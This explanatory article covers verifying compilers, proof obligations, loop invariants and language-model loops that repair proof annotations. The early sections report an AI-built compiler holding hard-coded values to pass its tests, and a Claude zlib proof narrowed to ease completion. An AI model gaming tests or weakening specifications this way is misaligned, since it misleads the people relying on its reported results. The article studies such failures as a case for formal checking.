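# Checking AI-written code with a push-button verifying compiler: contracts, loop invariants and the limits of automatic repair

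## What a verifying compiler is and why AI-written code raises the question

A verifying compiler accepts a program only if it can prove automatically that the program meets its contract, a written statement of what the code must do. Like an ordinary compiler, it translates source code into something a machine can run and rejects programs that break the rules of the language, but it also rejects any program that might violate its contract on some input. Computer scientists have pursued the idea since the 1960s, chiefly for safety-critical software. Such a compiler could also check the code that AI models now write in bulk and that nobody has read.

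AI now writes a great deal of code. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) covers the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before its stock-market listing. According to the filing, the company's model, Claude, wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, and its engineers increasingly "direct and review". Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole batch of changes, so the 90% is hard to compare with other firms' figures. The increase in output per engineer matters more here. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a colleague needed an hour to review a day's output in 2024, reviewing a day's output with the same care would now take over 45 hours.

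Some reviewers accept AI-written code without reading it. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described doing this with every change a model proposed, though he works more cautiously on code he cares about. Tests help, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought of, and a model can learn to pass them without making the code do what it was meant to do. De Moura's example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Claude agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile a working Linux, but it also contained values hard-coded to make its tests pass.

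Kleppmann (2025) concludes in *Prediction* that we should have AI prove its code correct and skip the human review. He expects programmers to stop reading AI-written source code for the same reason they stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce. This analogy assumes that someone has specified what the AI-written code should do as exactly as source code specifies what machine code should do.

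### The grand challenge

The British computer scientist Tony Hoare made the verifying compiler famous in January 2003, when *The Verifying Compiler* proposed it as a "grand challenge", a goal that could occupy a research community for ten years or more and take up to a thousand person-years of work. He was reviving an old project. Alan Turing had used assertions (statements that should be true at a given point in a program) to check a large routine in 1949, John McCarthy suggested in 1963 that computers could check their own programs, and Robert Floyd combined the two ideas in 1967. Researchers gave up in the 1970s, after early attempts ran into the limits of the computers of the day. By 2003 Hoare thought most of the obstacles had shrunk, because computers were faster, programs for solving logical formulas were much better, and there was a large stock of open-source code worth verifying.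 Two years later, *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research* credited the original challenge to Jim King and gave the field fifteen years to meet it.

In Hoare's 2003 definition, a verifying compiler checks a program against types, assertions and other "redundant" annotations in it. They are redundant because the code alone already determines what the machine will do. The annotations separately specify what it should do, so an error in the code can go undetected only where the annotations contain the same error or don't specify the correct behavior. Hoare hoped that programmers would come to write the annotations before the code. If a single model writes both together, there is less reason to expect their errors to be independent.

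Leino and Schulte describe how such a compiler works in *A Verifying Compiler for a Multi-threaded Object-Oriented Language*. The compiler generates logical formulas, called verification conditions, from the program, its contracts and the rules of the language. If all the formulas are valid, the program satisfies its contracts. The compiler passes them to a prover, in their case an SMT solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula about numbers, arrays and the like true, or shows that none exist. When a proof fails, the user gets an error message and repairs the program or its specification. Their example is Spec#, an extension of Microsoft's C#, and they name SPARK and B as earlier verifying compilers.

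Leino and Schulte also apply the term to systems in which a person guides the prover by hand, which "push-button" excludes. In *Building a push-button RESOLVE verifier*, Adcock, Bronish and colleagues (2011) define the aim as having the developer supply specifications and annotated code but take no other direct part in the verification, just as nobody helps an ordinary compiler produce machine code.

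The developer still has to write a loop invariant for most loops, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Sitaraman and Weide (2013), in *Verified Software Components*, explain that people write the invariants because a verifier can check and use one more easily than it can invent one. They add that writing invariants takes education and experience. They describe their tools as sound, meaning they never pass a program that breaks its contract, but incomplete, meaning they sometimes reject a program that meets it, for example because the invariant was too weak or the prover ran out of time. Hoare warned in 2003 that many proofs would fail because a fairly obvious precondition was missing, even though the code had no error. A rejection therefore gives less information than an acceptance, which makes it harder for a human or machine author to decide what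 to change next.

### Contracts, tested or proved

The contracts come from design by contract, a style of programming that Bertrand Meyer named in the 1980s in connection with his programming language Eiffel. The style is modeled on business contracts. Each operation has a precondition, which the caller must ensure, and a postcondition, which the operation must satisfy in return.

Sitaraman and Weide teach the idea with a clock. Suppose it is midnight: what did a 24-hour clock show 67 hours ago? It showed five in the morning. The general operation, `clockMod(a, b)`, starts at 0 on a clock face with *b* positions and moves the hand *a* steps, backwards if *a* is negative. Its contract has two lines:

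- requires *b* > 0
- ensures clockMod = *a* mod *b*

Many programmers call Java's `%` operator "mod", so the obvious implementation is `return a % b`. For 67 and 24 it correctly gives 19, but for −67 and 24 it gives −19, which is wrong because a clock has no position −19. The `%` operator computes the remainder of a division, which agrees with mod only when *a* is not negative or is a multiple of *b*. A test suite without negative numbers would not expose the mistake.

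Eiffel can evaluate the postcondition each time the operation finishes, so the first call with −67 stops with an error that names the broken clause. This catches the bug only if somebody makes that call while the checks are on. Developers commonly switch them off in the released version to save time, and then the user gets −19. A verifying compiler has to prove the postcondition for every *a* and every positive *b* before the program runs. It cannot do so for `a % b`, so the program does not compile.

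The usual fix is `((a % b) + b) % b`, which correctly gives 5, but it fails in Java for very large clocks. A Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, so if *b* is two billion and *a* is one less, the sum overflows and the result is −294,967,297. Few testers would think of trying that case, but a verifier that models machine integers accurately will reject the fix until the programmer rewrites it or adds an upper limit on *b* to the precondition.

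Contracts also show which component is at fault. In *Integrating Components, Contracts, and Reasoning in CS Curricula with RESOLVE*, Heym, Sivilotti and colleagues give students an operation that adds a number to every entry in a queue. Its contract allows an empty queue, but its code removes an entry before checking that there is one. Removal has the precondition that the queue is not empty, so the fault is in the calling code rather than in the removal operation. To find this error, a verifier needs only the removal operation's contract, not its code. Verification can therefore proceed one component at a time, and without that it would be unlikely to work on programs of realistic size.

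Contracts checked by proof can also use a richer language than contracts checked at run time, because their clauses don't have to be executable. A clause can be any statement in the mathematics that the prover supports. In RESOLVE, for example, contracts describe a queue as a mathematical string of entries, whatever arrays or pointers the implementer uses underneath. Heym and colleagues see executable contracts as a problem for teaching because students easily confuse the mathematical model with the implementation.

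### RESOLVE, Dafny, Verus and Lean

RESOLVE is a research language from groups at Clemson University, Ohio State University and elsewhere. In *Using a Push-Button Verifying Compiler to Build Verified Software Components*, Sitaraman presents it as a single language for specifications and programs, with a compiler that verifies one component at a time. Its designers refined the notation over about thirty years, especially for undergraduates, and students use the verifier through a web page. There is no known trial of a language model in RESOLVE, so the evidence on models comes from Dafny, Verus and similar systems.

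Leino later designed Dafny, a programming language with contracts and loop invariants built in. Dafny sends its verification conditions to an SMT solver, normally Z3. When the solver cannot prove a condition, the programmer adds intermediate assertions and tries again. Dafny is the closest widely used relative of RESOLVE, and Sitaraman and Weide class both as tools for verifying a program's full behaviour.

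Verus brings the same approach to Rust, a systems language whose ordinary compiler already rules out many memory errors. Programmers write contracts and proof hints in a syntax close to Rust's, and an SMT solver again does the proving. Willison (2025) groups Dafny and Verus with Nagini, a verifier for Python, and cites a March 2025 JetBrains study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now several generations old, got promising results in all three.

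Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. A Lean proof, by contrast, is a text that a mathematician, a search program or an AI model can write. A small program called the kernel, a few thousand lines long, then checks every step, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. According to Lean (2026), slides from the project itself, independent kernels have been written in several languages, and a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

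Proof assistants were kept out of ordinary software by the labour of writing the proofs. Kleppmann cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C. By 2009 its proof, written in an older assistant called Isabelle, had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Push-button verifiers were one way to avoid that work. Having a model write the proof script is another, and the two may come to feel much the same to the person waiting for the result.

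De Moura thinks the push-button design is the wrong one for AI. He argues that a solver that returns only pass or fail, with no intermediate state, gives a model nothing to learn from, and that proofs that depend on a solver's heuristics often break when the solver changes. He has a stake because he created Lean, but he also created Z3 and knows what he is criticising. The complaint about feedback seems overstated, since Leino and Schulte's design returns error messages for failed proofs. However, users can seldom tell from the message why the solver failed, and they often have to guess which extra assertion would help. The complaint about stability is harder to answer, because code that a team has not touched may stop verifying after a solver update.

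### The gate and its two questions

A gate is an automatic check that code must pass before anyone merges it into a project or runs it. Many teams already use their test suite this way. A verifying compiler used as a gate rejects code whose proof fails, however plausible the code looks and whoever wrote it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls one version of this "vericoding". A human writes the formal specification, an AI writes both the program and the proof, and a small proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Kleppmann similarly argues that hallucination does little harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

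Whether this works depends on two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the model can get the compiler to complete a proof, and whether that proof means the code is right.

De Moura reports an experiment in which Claude proved a theorem that leaves out some of what a user would want. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. With minimal human guidance, Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and decompressing it again returns the original, at every compression level. The theorem guarantees nothing for larger files. The limit is there because it made Claude's proof easier to finish, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. More importantly, the theorem doesn't require the compressor to make anything smaller, so it would also hold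 for a "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged. Claude's version does compress, and it passed zlib's existing tests.

De Moura writes in the same essay that a proof "cannot be gamed". That holds if the contract is fixed and covers everything its author wanted. Hoare's 2003 plan allowed contracts that cover much less. He distinguished structural integrity (for instance, the program does not write past the end of a buffer), partial specification of what the program does, and total specification, which he doubted was always worth writing. A program can pass verification at any of these levels, and the compiler reports the same result each time.

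## How contracts and loop invariants become proof obligations

A verifying compiler uses a verification condition (VC) generator to produce the formulas it has to prove. The generator applies fixed rules to the code, the contracts and annotations such as loop invariants, usually producing many small VCs instead of one large one. The prover returns a verdict on each VC, and the compiler rejects the program if any of them fails.

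Each VC has a goal and some givens, which are facts the prover may use to prove the goal. *F-IDEs with Features and VCs Designed to Assist Human Reasoning* (Sun, Welch and Sitaraman, 2021) gives a simple example from RESOLVE. An operation takes the top entry off a stack and should put it back, but the line that puts it back is commented out. The goal of the resulting VC is *S* = ⟨*e*⟩ o *S*, where ⟨*e*⟩ is a string containing only the entry *e*, and "o" joins two strings. No stack equals itself with an extra entry on top, so a reader can see that the proof must fail and roughly why.

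### Working backwards from the postcondition

RESOLVE's generator starts from what must be true at the end of an operation. It removes the statements one at a time, from last to first, and rewrites the goal at each step until no code is left. Rewriting of this kind goes back to Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition. For a statement *A* and a condition *Q*, wp(*A*, *Q*) is true in exactly those states from which *A* runs without error and, if it finishes, leaves *Q* true. Leino and Schulte define it for each kind of statement in their language, including these three:

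- Assignment: wp(*x* := *E*, *Q*) is *Q* with *E* in place of *x*.
- Sequence: wp(*A*; *B*, *Q*) is wp(*A*, wp(*B*, *Q*)).
- Procedure call: wp(call *P*, *Q*) is the precondition of *P* and, for all new values of the variables *P* may change, "the postcondition of *P* implies *Q*".

The assignment rule works backward. If *i* ≤ 1 must be true after `i := i + 1`, then *i* + 1 ≤ 1, or *i* ≤ 0, must be true before it. The sequence rule applies this repeatedly, so the condition needed before the last statement becomes the goal for the statement before it. When the generator reaches the top of the operation, the prover must show that the precondition implies the resulting condition.

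In *Reflections on Verifying Software with Whiley*, Pearce and Groves describe a language they designed for verification and give a small example. A function takes an integer *x* and returns *x* − 1. The precondition is that *x* is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result is also at least 0. Substituting *x* − 1 for the result in the postcondition gives the verification condition (VC) "*x* ≥ 0 implies *x* − 1 ≥ 0". This holds for every permitted input except 0, so the compiler rejects the function.

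The call rule uses a procedure's contract, not its body. At a call, the generator makes the precondition a goal. It then treats the variables that the procedure may change as having arbitrary new values that satisfy the postcondition. When the compiler verifies the procedure itself, it assumes the precondition and has to prove the postcondition. Each proof establishes what the other assumes, so the compiler can check every procedure separately. If somebody rewrites a procedure's body but keeps its contract, the compiler has to check the new body, but the callers' proofs remain valid because they never depended on the old one.

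As a result, a caller's proof can fail to establish something the procedure's body guarantees. Becker, Lourenço and Marché (2021), in *Explaining Counterexamples with Giant-Step Assertion Checking*, give an example in which the procedure `set_x` takes a number *n* and sets the variable *x* to *n* + 1, but its postcondition promises only that *x* > *n*. The main program calls `set_x(2)` and then asserts that *x* = 3. The assertion is true every time the program runs, but the VC is "for every new value of *x*, *x* > 2 implies *x* = 3", which is false because 4 is also greater than 2.

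### Swapping two integers

The first example that Kabbani, Welch and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Reasoning Using an Iterative Approach with an Integrated Web IDE*, put in front of students at Clemson is an operation called Exchange, which swaps two integers by arithmetic. Its postcondition is I = #J and J = #I, where # marks the value a variable had when the operation began. Three statements do the work:

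- `I := I + J`
- `J := I - J`
- `I := I - J`

RESOLVE generates eight VCs for this code. Each half of the postcondition produces one. The other six come from the arithmetic, because addition and subtraction in RESOLVE are operations with their own contracts. Their preconditions require the result to be no smaller than the smallest integer the machine can hold and no larger than the largest, so each of the three statements produces two VCs.

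The two postcondition VCs are easy to prove by working backwards through the code. The last statement turns I = #J into I − J = #J. The middle one turns this into I − (I − J) = #J, which simplifies to J = #J, and the first statement leaves that unchanged. J = #J is true by definition at the start of the operation. The other VC can be proved the same way.

The prover proves four of the six overflow VCs. The subtractions are safe because their results are the two original values, which fit. The sum in the first statement may not fit, so the two VCs about it, named 0_1 and 0_2, stay unproved. With 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, swapping 100 and 50 would require storing 150, which is too large, and swapping −100 and −50 would require storing −150, which is too small.

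The students repair this by adding a precondition that I + J lies within the machine's bounds. The precondition then appears among the givens, the two goals follow from it immediately, and all eight VCs are proved. The code doesn't change, but every caller must now prove that the sum fits, so a caller holding 100 and 50 will fail verification at the call. An implementation that swapped the values through a third variable would not have summed them, so it would not have needed the precondition. The repair makes the proof succeed by weakening the contract, which may be fine in a classroom but needs careful consideration in a library that other people use.

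Whether those VCs exist depends on how the verifier models integers. On a machine whose integers wrap around, as Java's do, Exchange would work without the precondition. In 8 bits, 100 + 50 gives −106, and the two subtractions then wrap back to 100 and 50. Programs in general don't recover from overflow this way. According to Pearce and Groves, the tools for JML (a specification language for Java) and Spec# assumed that integers never overflow, an assumption they call unsound. A tool built on it would also accept the usual fix for the clock operation, even though that fix overflows on very large clocks. Whiley avoids the problem by giving programs integers of unlimited size, which makes them somewhat slower.

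### Loops

The backward method runs into trouble at a loop, because the generator cannot know how many passes there will be. The loop invariant gets round this. Take a loop with condition *B*, invariant *Inv* and a condition *Q* that must be true afterwards. The generator produces VCs for three things:

- Entry: *Inv* is true when execution first reaches the loop.
- Preservation: if *Inv* and *B* are both true before a pass, *Inv* is true after it.
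- Exit: if *Inv* is true and *B* is false, *Q* is true.

This is proof by induction. The entry check establishes that the invariant holds before the first pass, and the preservation check establishes that each pass keeps it true, so it holds whenever the loop stops, however many passes it took. Leino and Schulte implement the rule by having the verifier analyse a single arbitrary pass. The verifier gives every variable that the loop changes an arbitrary value and assumes only that those values satisfy the invariant when the pass begins.

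Anything the invariant leaves out is therefore lost. In one of Pearce and Groves's examples, a function receives a positive number *x*, starts *i* at 0 and adds *x* to it until *i* is at least 10. The invariant is *i* ≥ 0, and the program is obviously correct. But the textbook rule carries only the invariant and the loop condition into the loop, so the fact that *x* is positive is lost. The prover then has to allow for *x* = −5, which would take *i* from 0 to −5 and break the invariant. Adding *x* ≥ 0 to the invariant repairs the proof. Whiley's compiler makes this addition unnecessary by detecting variables that the loop doesn't change. In RESOLVE, the programmer can list the variables a loop changes, and without that list the verifier assumes the loop may change all of them.

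The three conditions don't guarantee that the loop stops. A loop that runs for ever never reaches its exit, so the program counts as meeting any postcondition. A proof that leaves this possibility open shows only partial correctness. To rule it out, the author supplies a termination measure, a natural number that every pass must reduce. The loop must then end, because a natural number cannot decrease for ever. Sitaraman and Weide use a loop that moves entries from a stack *S* to a stack *Temp*. The length of *S* works as a measure because it falls by one with each pass, while the length of *Temp* rises and so cannot be used. The prover checks the measure too, so a wrong one leads to a failed VC rather than a false proof.

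### Finding the invariant for Flip_onto

Kabbani and colleagues teach invariants with an operation called Flip_onto, which moves the entries of a stack S, one at a time, onto a stack T. If S holds (1, 2, 3) and T holds (9), with the top entry written first, T should end as (3, 2, 1, 9). The postcondition is T = Reverse(#S) o #T. A variable D records the depth of S. While D is not 0, the loop pops an entry from S, pushes it onto T and updates D.

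Beginners start with the invariant "true", which every state satisfies, so it gives the prover no information. The prover then can't prove the postcondition, or VC 1_1 and VC 1_2, which come from the calls to Pop and Push. Pop requires a stack that isn't empty. The givens include D ≠ 0, because the loop is still running, but nothing relates D to S, so the prover can't rule out that D is 3 while S is empty.

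The student adds |S| = D, where |S| is the length of S. If D is not 0, then S is not empty, so the prover can prove VC 1_1. VC 2_2, for the postcondition, still fails. The prover can now show that S is empty at the end of the loop, but it has no information about T, which could be (7) or any other value.

An obvious next step is to copy the missing statement from the postcondition into the invariant, which becomes |S| = D and T = Reverse(#S) o #T. The postcondition VC, now numbered 2_3, then succeeds because its goal is among its givens. But the VC for the invariant itself now fails, because an invariant must be true before the first pass, when T is still (9), and the new clause describes T after the last pass.

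The student needs a statement that is true while the job is half-finished: Reverse(S) o T = Reverse(#S) o #T. Reversing whatever is left in S and putting it on top of the current T would always give the same final stack. The trace shows the difference between the two candidates.

| After pass | S | T | D | Is T = Reverse(#S) o #T? | Reverse(S) o T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3) | (9) | 3 | no | (3, 2, 1, 9) |
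| 1 | (2, 3) | (1, 9) | 2 | no | (3, 2, 1, 9) |
| 2 | (3) | (2, 1, 9) | 1 | no | (3, 2, 1, 9) |
| 3 | | (3, 2, 1, 9) | 0 | yes | (3, 2, 1, 9) |

Together with |S| = D, this invariant satisfies all three conditions. At entry S is #S and T is #T, so the two sides are identical. Each pass moves the top entry of S to the top of T, which leaves Reverse(S) o T unchanged because the entry moves from the end of Reverse(S) to the start of T. When the loop ends, D is 0, so S and Reverse(S) are empty and the invariant reduces to the postcondition. The invariant is probably enough to prove the Push VC as well. RESOLVE's stacks have a maximum depth, and the invariant keeps the combined length of S and T constant, so T cannot run out of room if the operation's precondition guarantees that all the entries fit.

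Some failed VCs were more useful to the student than others. The student could more or less work out the repair from VC 1_1 itself, since its goal was about the length of S and its givens were about D. The failure of the copied postcondition showed that the clause was wrong but not what should replace it, and Kabbani and colleagues describe the last step as a "cognitive leap". Sitaraman and Weide narrow the search by teaching students to look for a statement that becomes the required result once the loop condition is false, and then check that it is an invariant. For a similar stack operation, they also accept an invariant found by looking in the trace for something that doesn't change: the reverse of what has moved, followed by what is left, is always the original stack.

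### Why no algorithm finds every invariant

The compiler can find suitable invariants itself for many loops, but no algorithm can do it for every program. Suppose an algorithm could find, for every program that meets a contract saying it never finishes, an invariant whose VCs a prover can prove. We could then find out whether any given program ever stops by running the program and the algorithm side by side. Either the program would finish or the algorithm would produce a proof that it never will. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can settle this question for all programs, so no such algorithm exists.

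Blass and Gurevich point out in *Inadequacy of Computable Loop Invariants* that the set of all states a loop can reach is always an invariant, and a strong enough logic can express it as a formula. But they also construct a program consisting of one loop over three variables, all starting at 0, whose only arithmetic is adding one, doubling and halving. The program never stops, and every invariant strong enough to prove this is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every state, whether the invariant is true in it.

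A verifier might instead look only for simple invariants, such as those in linear arithmetic, where a formula may add variables and multiply them by constants but not by each other. Shoham (2018), in *Undecidability of Inferring Linear Integer Invariants*, shows that even a short, correct program may have no invariant of this kind. The program takes a positive number *x* and has two loops. The first runs *x* times and adds *x* to *y1* each time. The second runs 2*x* times and adds *x* to *y2* each time. At the end *y1* is *x*² and *y2* is 2*x*², and the program asserts that *y2* = 2 × *y1*.

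Between the loops, *y1* is *x*², so it is 4 when *x* is 2 and 16 when *x* is 4. Any linear formula is a finite collection of pieces, and a piece that contains two states also contains the state halfway between them if that state's values are whole numbers. Since *x* can take infinitely many even values, at least one piece must contain two of the corresponding states. If they are the two above, the piece also contains *x* = 3 with *y1* = 10, which the program never reaches because 3² is 9. From there the second loop would add 3 six times and finish with *y2* = 18, while 2 × *y1* is 20. The formula therefore allows a state that leads to a failed assertion, so it cannot prove that the assertion always holds. Any other pair of these states causes the same problem.

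An invariant that multiplies variables does work, because in the first loop *y1* is always *x* times the number of passes completed so far. Shoham also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a linear invariant exists. The proof runs this program in parallel with an arbitrary simple computer, so that the combination has a linear invariant exactly when the computer halts.

These results rule out a method that always works, but they reveal little about the loops in ordinary software, because Shoham built the program to defeat linear invariants and Blass and Gurevich's loop encodes an entire computer. Pearce and Groves found that several simple cases came up often enough in practice to justify having a compiler handle them automatically. For other loops, someone has to guess an invariant. The compiler checks the guess, so it can come from a student or a language model.

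### Four reasons a VC stays unproved

When the prover fails to prove a verification condition (VC), the code may be wrong, the contract may be wrong, an annotation may be inadequate, or the VC may be true but beyond the prover's ability. Each cause calls for a different repair. Other sources classify the causes differently. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks*, part of the user guide for the SPARK verifier, lists six, three of which concern the limits of the tool. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) lists seven, including bugs in the prover, in the underlying solver and in the formal description of the programming language.

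Wrong code is the cause in the queue example that Kabbani and colleagues use. An operation called Invert should reverse a queue. It removes the first entry, calls itself to reverse the rest, and puts the removed entry back with Inject, which adds to the front. The prover proves three VCs and fails on the fourth, numbered 0_3. To see why, call the removed entry *E* and the rest of the queue *R*. The code delivers ⟨*E*⟩ o Reverse(*R*). The contract asks for the reverse of the whole queue, which is Reverse(*R*) o ⟨*E*⟩. The goal therefore comes down to

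⟨*E*⟩ o Reverse(*R*) = Reverse(*R*) o ⟨*E*⟩

and this is false in general, because the order in which strings are joined matters. For the queue (1, 2, 3) the left side is (1, 3, 2) and the right side is (3, 2, 1). The entry is at the wrong end, and replacing Inject with Enqueue, which adds to the back, fixes the code.

The actual program, however, would return (1, 2, 3) unchanged rather than (1, 3, 2), because every recursive call makes the same mistake. The VC gives a different result because the verifier applies the call rule to recursive calls too. It assumes that the inner call meets its contract, even though the body being verified does not. The values in a failed VC can therefore differ from those a debugger would show. The assumption isn't circular as long as a termination measure guarantees that each inner call works on a shorter queue.

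Exchange's contract was wrong, or at least incomplete, but VCs 0_1 and 0_2 don't show that the contract was at fault. A failed VC of this kind shows only that the code and contract disagree, and the author has to decide which one matches the intended behavior. For this reason, *Your Proof Fails?* (Petiot, Kosmatov and colleagues, 2015) puts wrong code and wrong contracts in a single class, "non-compliance".

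The early versions of Flip_onto had correct code and a correct contract, but their annotations were inadequate. Some were true but too weak, and the one copied from the postcondition was false as an invariant. A called procedure's postcondition can also be too weak, as with `set_x`, and AdaCore and Petiot et al. both treat this as the same problem. The repair is different, though, because strengthening that postcondition changes a contract that other code may rely on.

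Petiot and colleagues give a C example of a true formula that their prover cannot prove. The program works on arrays that begin with 0 and in which each later entry is at least 0 and at most one more than the entry before it, such as 0, 1, 1, 2. The program adds 1 to an entry, which cannot overflow because an entry in such an array is never larger than its position. A person sees this quickly, but proving it takes induction along the array, which the prover does not do. The VC stays unproved until the programmer states the fact as a lemma. The tool then uses the lemma without proving it, which is safe here only because the lemma is true.

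AdaCore warns that provers may also fail on simple checks that involve multiplication, division or exponents, and that they do not handle floating-point arithmetic precisely. The invariant that fixes Shoham's program contains a multiplication. Provers can also run out of time. RESOLVE's web version gives its prover very little time so that students get answers fast, and Sun and colleagues accept that some provable VCs will fail as a result. After three VCs fail, the prover does not attempt the rest.

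### "Not proved" and "false"

Even with a sound prover, "not proved" may mean that the formula is false, or only that the search ended without a result. Better engineering can make inconclusive searches rarer but can't eliminate them, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any sound set of rules for arithmetic with addition and multiplication leaves some true statements unprovable.

Bugs can also make a prover unsound, even if its designers intended it to be sound. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* notes that provers often have hundreds of thousands of lines of complex code, which makes bugs inevitable, and that a bug could cause a prover to accept a program that violates its specification. The prover that Kabbani and colleagues describe has fewer than 2,000 lines of Java, so there is less code in which to make mistakes.

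When a proof fails, an SMT solver can sometimes return more than "not proved". The verifier uses the solver to search for values that make all the givens true and the goal false. If the solver returns "unsat", no such values exist and the VC is proved. If it returns "sat", it has found such values, and the verifier can turn them into a counterexample, a set of values for the program's variables at particular lines. If the solver returns "unknown" or runs out of time, it may still provide values, but they aren't guaranteed to make the givens true and the goal false.

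A genuine counterexample to the VC shows that the formula is false, but the program may still be correct. For `set_x`, the solver would typically return *x* = 4 after the call, a value that satisfies the postcondition and violates the assertion but never occurs when the program runs. Searching for a bug or giving the solver more time would not help.

Becker and colleagues tell these cases apart by running the program up to twice on the values in the counterexample. The first run executes the program normally and checks every contract and annotation it reaches. If a check fails, the code conflicts with its specification. If none fails, a second, "giant-step" run skips the bodies of loops and procedures and takes their results from the counterexample. A failure that appears only in the second run shows that some postcondition or invariant is too weak.

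They try this on a function that computes whole-number square roots by counting down from *n* until the result *r* is small enough. After they delete the part of the invariant that keeps *r* from becoming too small, the postcondition VC fails with a counterexample in which *n* is 1. The ordinary run correctly returns 1, but in the giant-step run the loop ends with *r* = 0, which the remaining invariant allows. The postcondition then fails because 1 is not less than (0 + 1)². This gives the programmer the exact state that a better invariant must exclude, which a bare report of the failed VC would not include.

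How often such a diagnosis succeeds depends heavily on the programs. Petiot and colleagues, who search for test inputs instead of relying on the solver's values, took 20 verified C programs of 35 to 100 lines and made 928 variants with one change each. Of the 848 variants that no longer verified, their tool found a counterexample and a reason for the failure in 824, or 97%. They planted the faults themselves, one per program, which probably made diagnosis easier than it would be on unfinished code with several faults. Becker and colleagues had less success with an existing suite of 247 checks from SPARK. Their unfinished tool could not yet categorise the counterexamples for 154 of the checks, and it found that the counterexamples for 14 others were wrong.

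Showing that a proof failed because of the prover's limits is harder, since it requires showing that no counterexample exists. For the array program without its lemma, Petiot and colleagues' tool had too many paths to explore and returned "unknown". When they limited it to arrays of fewer than five entries, it explored every path and found no counterexample. That is a good reason to stop looking for a bug and write a lemma, although longer arrays could still have a counterexample.

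RESOLVE's own prover does not search for values that refute the goal, so it offers no counterexamples. Its users compare the goal with the givens to work out what is missing, as the Flip_onto students did. This is practical only if the list of givens is short. In five small components that Sun and colleagues examined, all 111 VCs originally had at least ten givens, most of them irrelevant. Their revised generator always keeps the conditions of `if` and `while` statements, but keeps any other given only if it shares a variable with the goal, directly or through other givens. After the change, all 111 VCs had fewer than ten givens, and 37 had five or more.

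## Whether a model can repair its own annotations

A language model can search for a loop invariant much as the students did for Flip_onto, by guessing one, running the verifier, reading the errors and guessing again. In annotation repair, the code and the contract stay fixed, and the model may change only the text that helps the proof, such as invariants, intermediate assertions, lemmas and termination measures. A bad guess wastes time and money, but it cannot get a faulty program accepted as long as the verifier is sound and the system forbids shortcuts such as `assume`, which makes the verifier accept a statement without proof.

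### The repair loop

Most systems run some version of this algorithm:

1. The model reads the code and the contract and proposes annotations.
2. The verifier generates the VCs and tries to prove them.
3. If it proves them all, the run ends with a verified program.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the error messages, usually with its previous attempt, and revises the annotations.
5. The run goes back to step 2 unless it has used up its budget of rounds, time or money.

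Clearing one error can create another, as the Flip_onto students found when they copied the postcondition into the invariant. A program may also have a dozen errors at once, so a system needs a way to choose which to work on next.

*VeruSteer* (2026) treats this choice as a problem of its own. In round *i*, Verus checks the program *c*ᵢ and returns the number of obligations it proved, the number of errors and the full error messages *e*ᵢ. The system picks one type of error, *t*ᵢ, and passes the first error of that type to a repair agent for such errors. The next program is

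*c*ᵢ₊₁ = Repair(*c*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ)

or *c*ᵢ again if the agent finds no acceptable revision. The run stops when the program verifies, when the system cannot find an error type in the messages, or after a fixed number of rounds. If the program doesn't compile, Verus attempts no proof at all, so one syntax error can hide everything else that is wrong.

*SKILLFORGE* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed rule that sorts Dafny's errors into four categories, each with its own repair procedure. The system also writes the code and the contract, so its repairs can change those too. For example, when Dafny cannot prove a postcondition, the system classifies the error as a gap in the specification and revises the contract. That would have been the wrong repair for the second version of Flip_onto, because the contract was correct and the proof failed on a weak invariant.

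Systems also differ in how much of the earlier rounds they show the model. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives it the full previous attempt, the verifier's response, and a notebook of lessons from all earlier attempts. A model rewrites the notebook after every round. This should make the system less likely to try the same failed invariant twice, without filling the prompt with old code.

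### Variants of the loop

One common improvement is to discard the invariants that fail. A model may propose five useful invariants and one false one, and the false one alone makes verification fail. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives the example of a loop that searches an array and returns early if it finds its target. If the loop reaches the end, the next line sets the answer *p* to the last position. The model added an invariant stating that *p* is already the last position when the loop reaches the end, which is false because that line has not run yet. The proof succeeds without this invariant because the postcondition doesn't need it. A plain repair loop could spend several rounds trying to fix the invariant.

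DafnyPro removes every clause that Dafny cannot prove to be an invariant, then runs Dafny again. It may have to repeat this because Dafny assumes all the clauses together at the start of a loop iteration, so removing one can make another unprovable. If the remaining clauses are too weak to prove the postcondition, DafnyPro restores the original set and returns to the model, since a failed clause may have been a flawed version of one the proof needs. *VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier tool, Loopy, filters a model's candidate invariants in a similar way.

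Another approach is to find where an assertion is missing before writing it. An error message may point to the postcondition when the missing assertion belongs twenty lines earlier. Laurel, a 2025 tool for Dafny, uses the verifier's diagnostics to find the right place, then has a model write the assertion.

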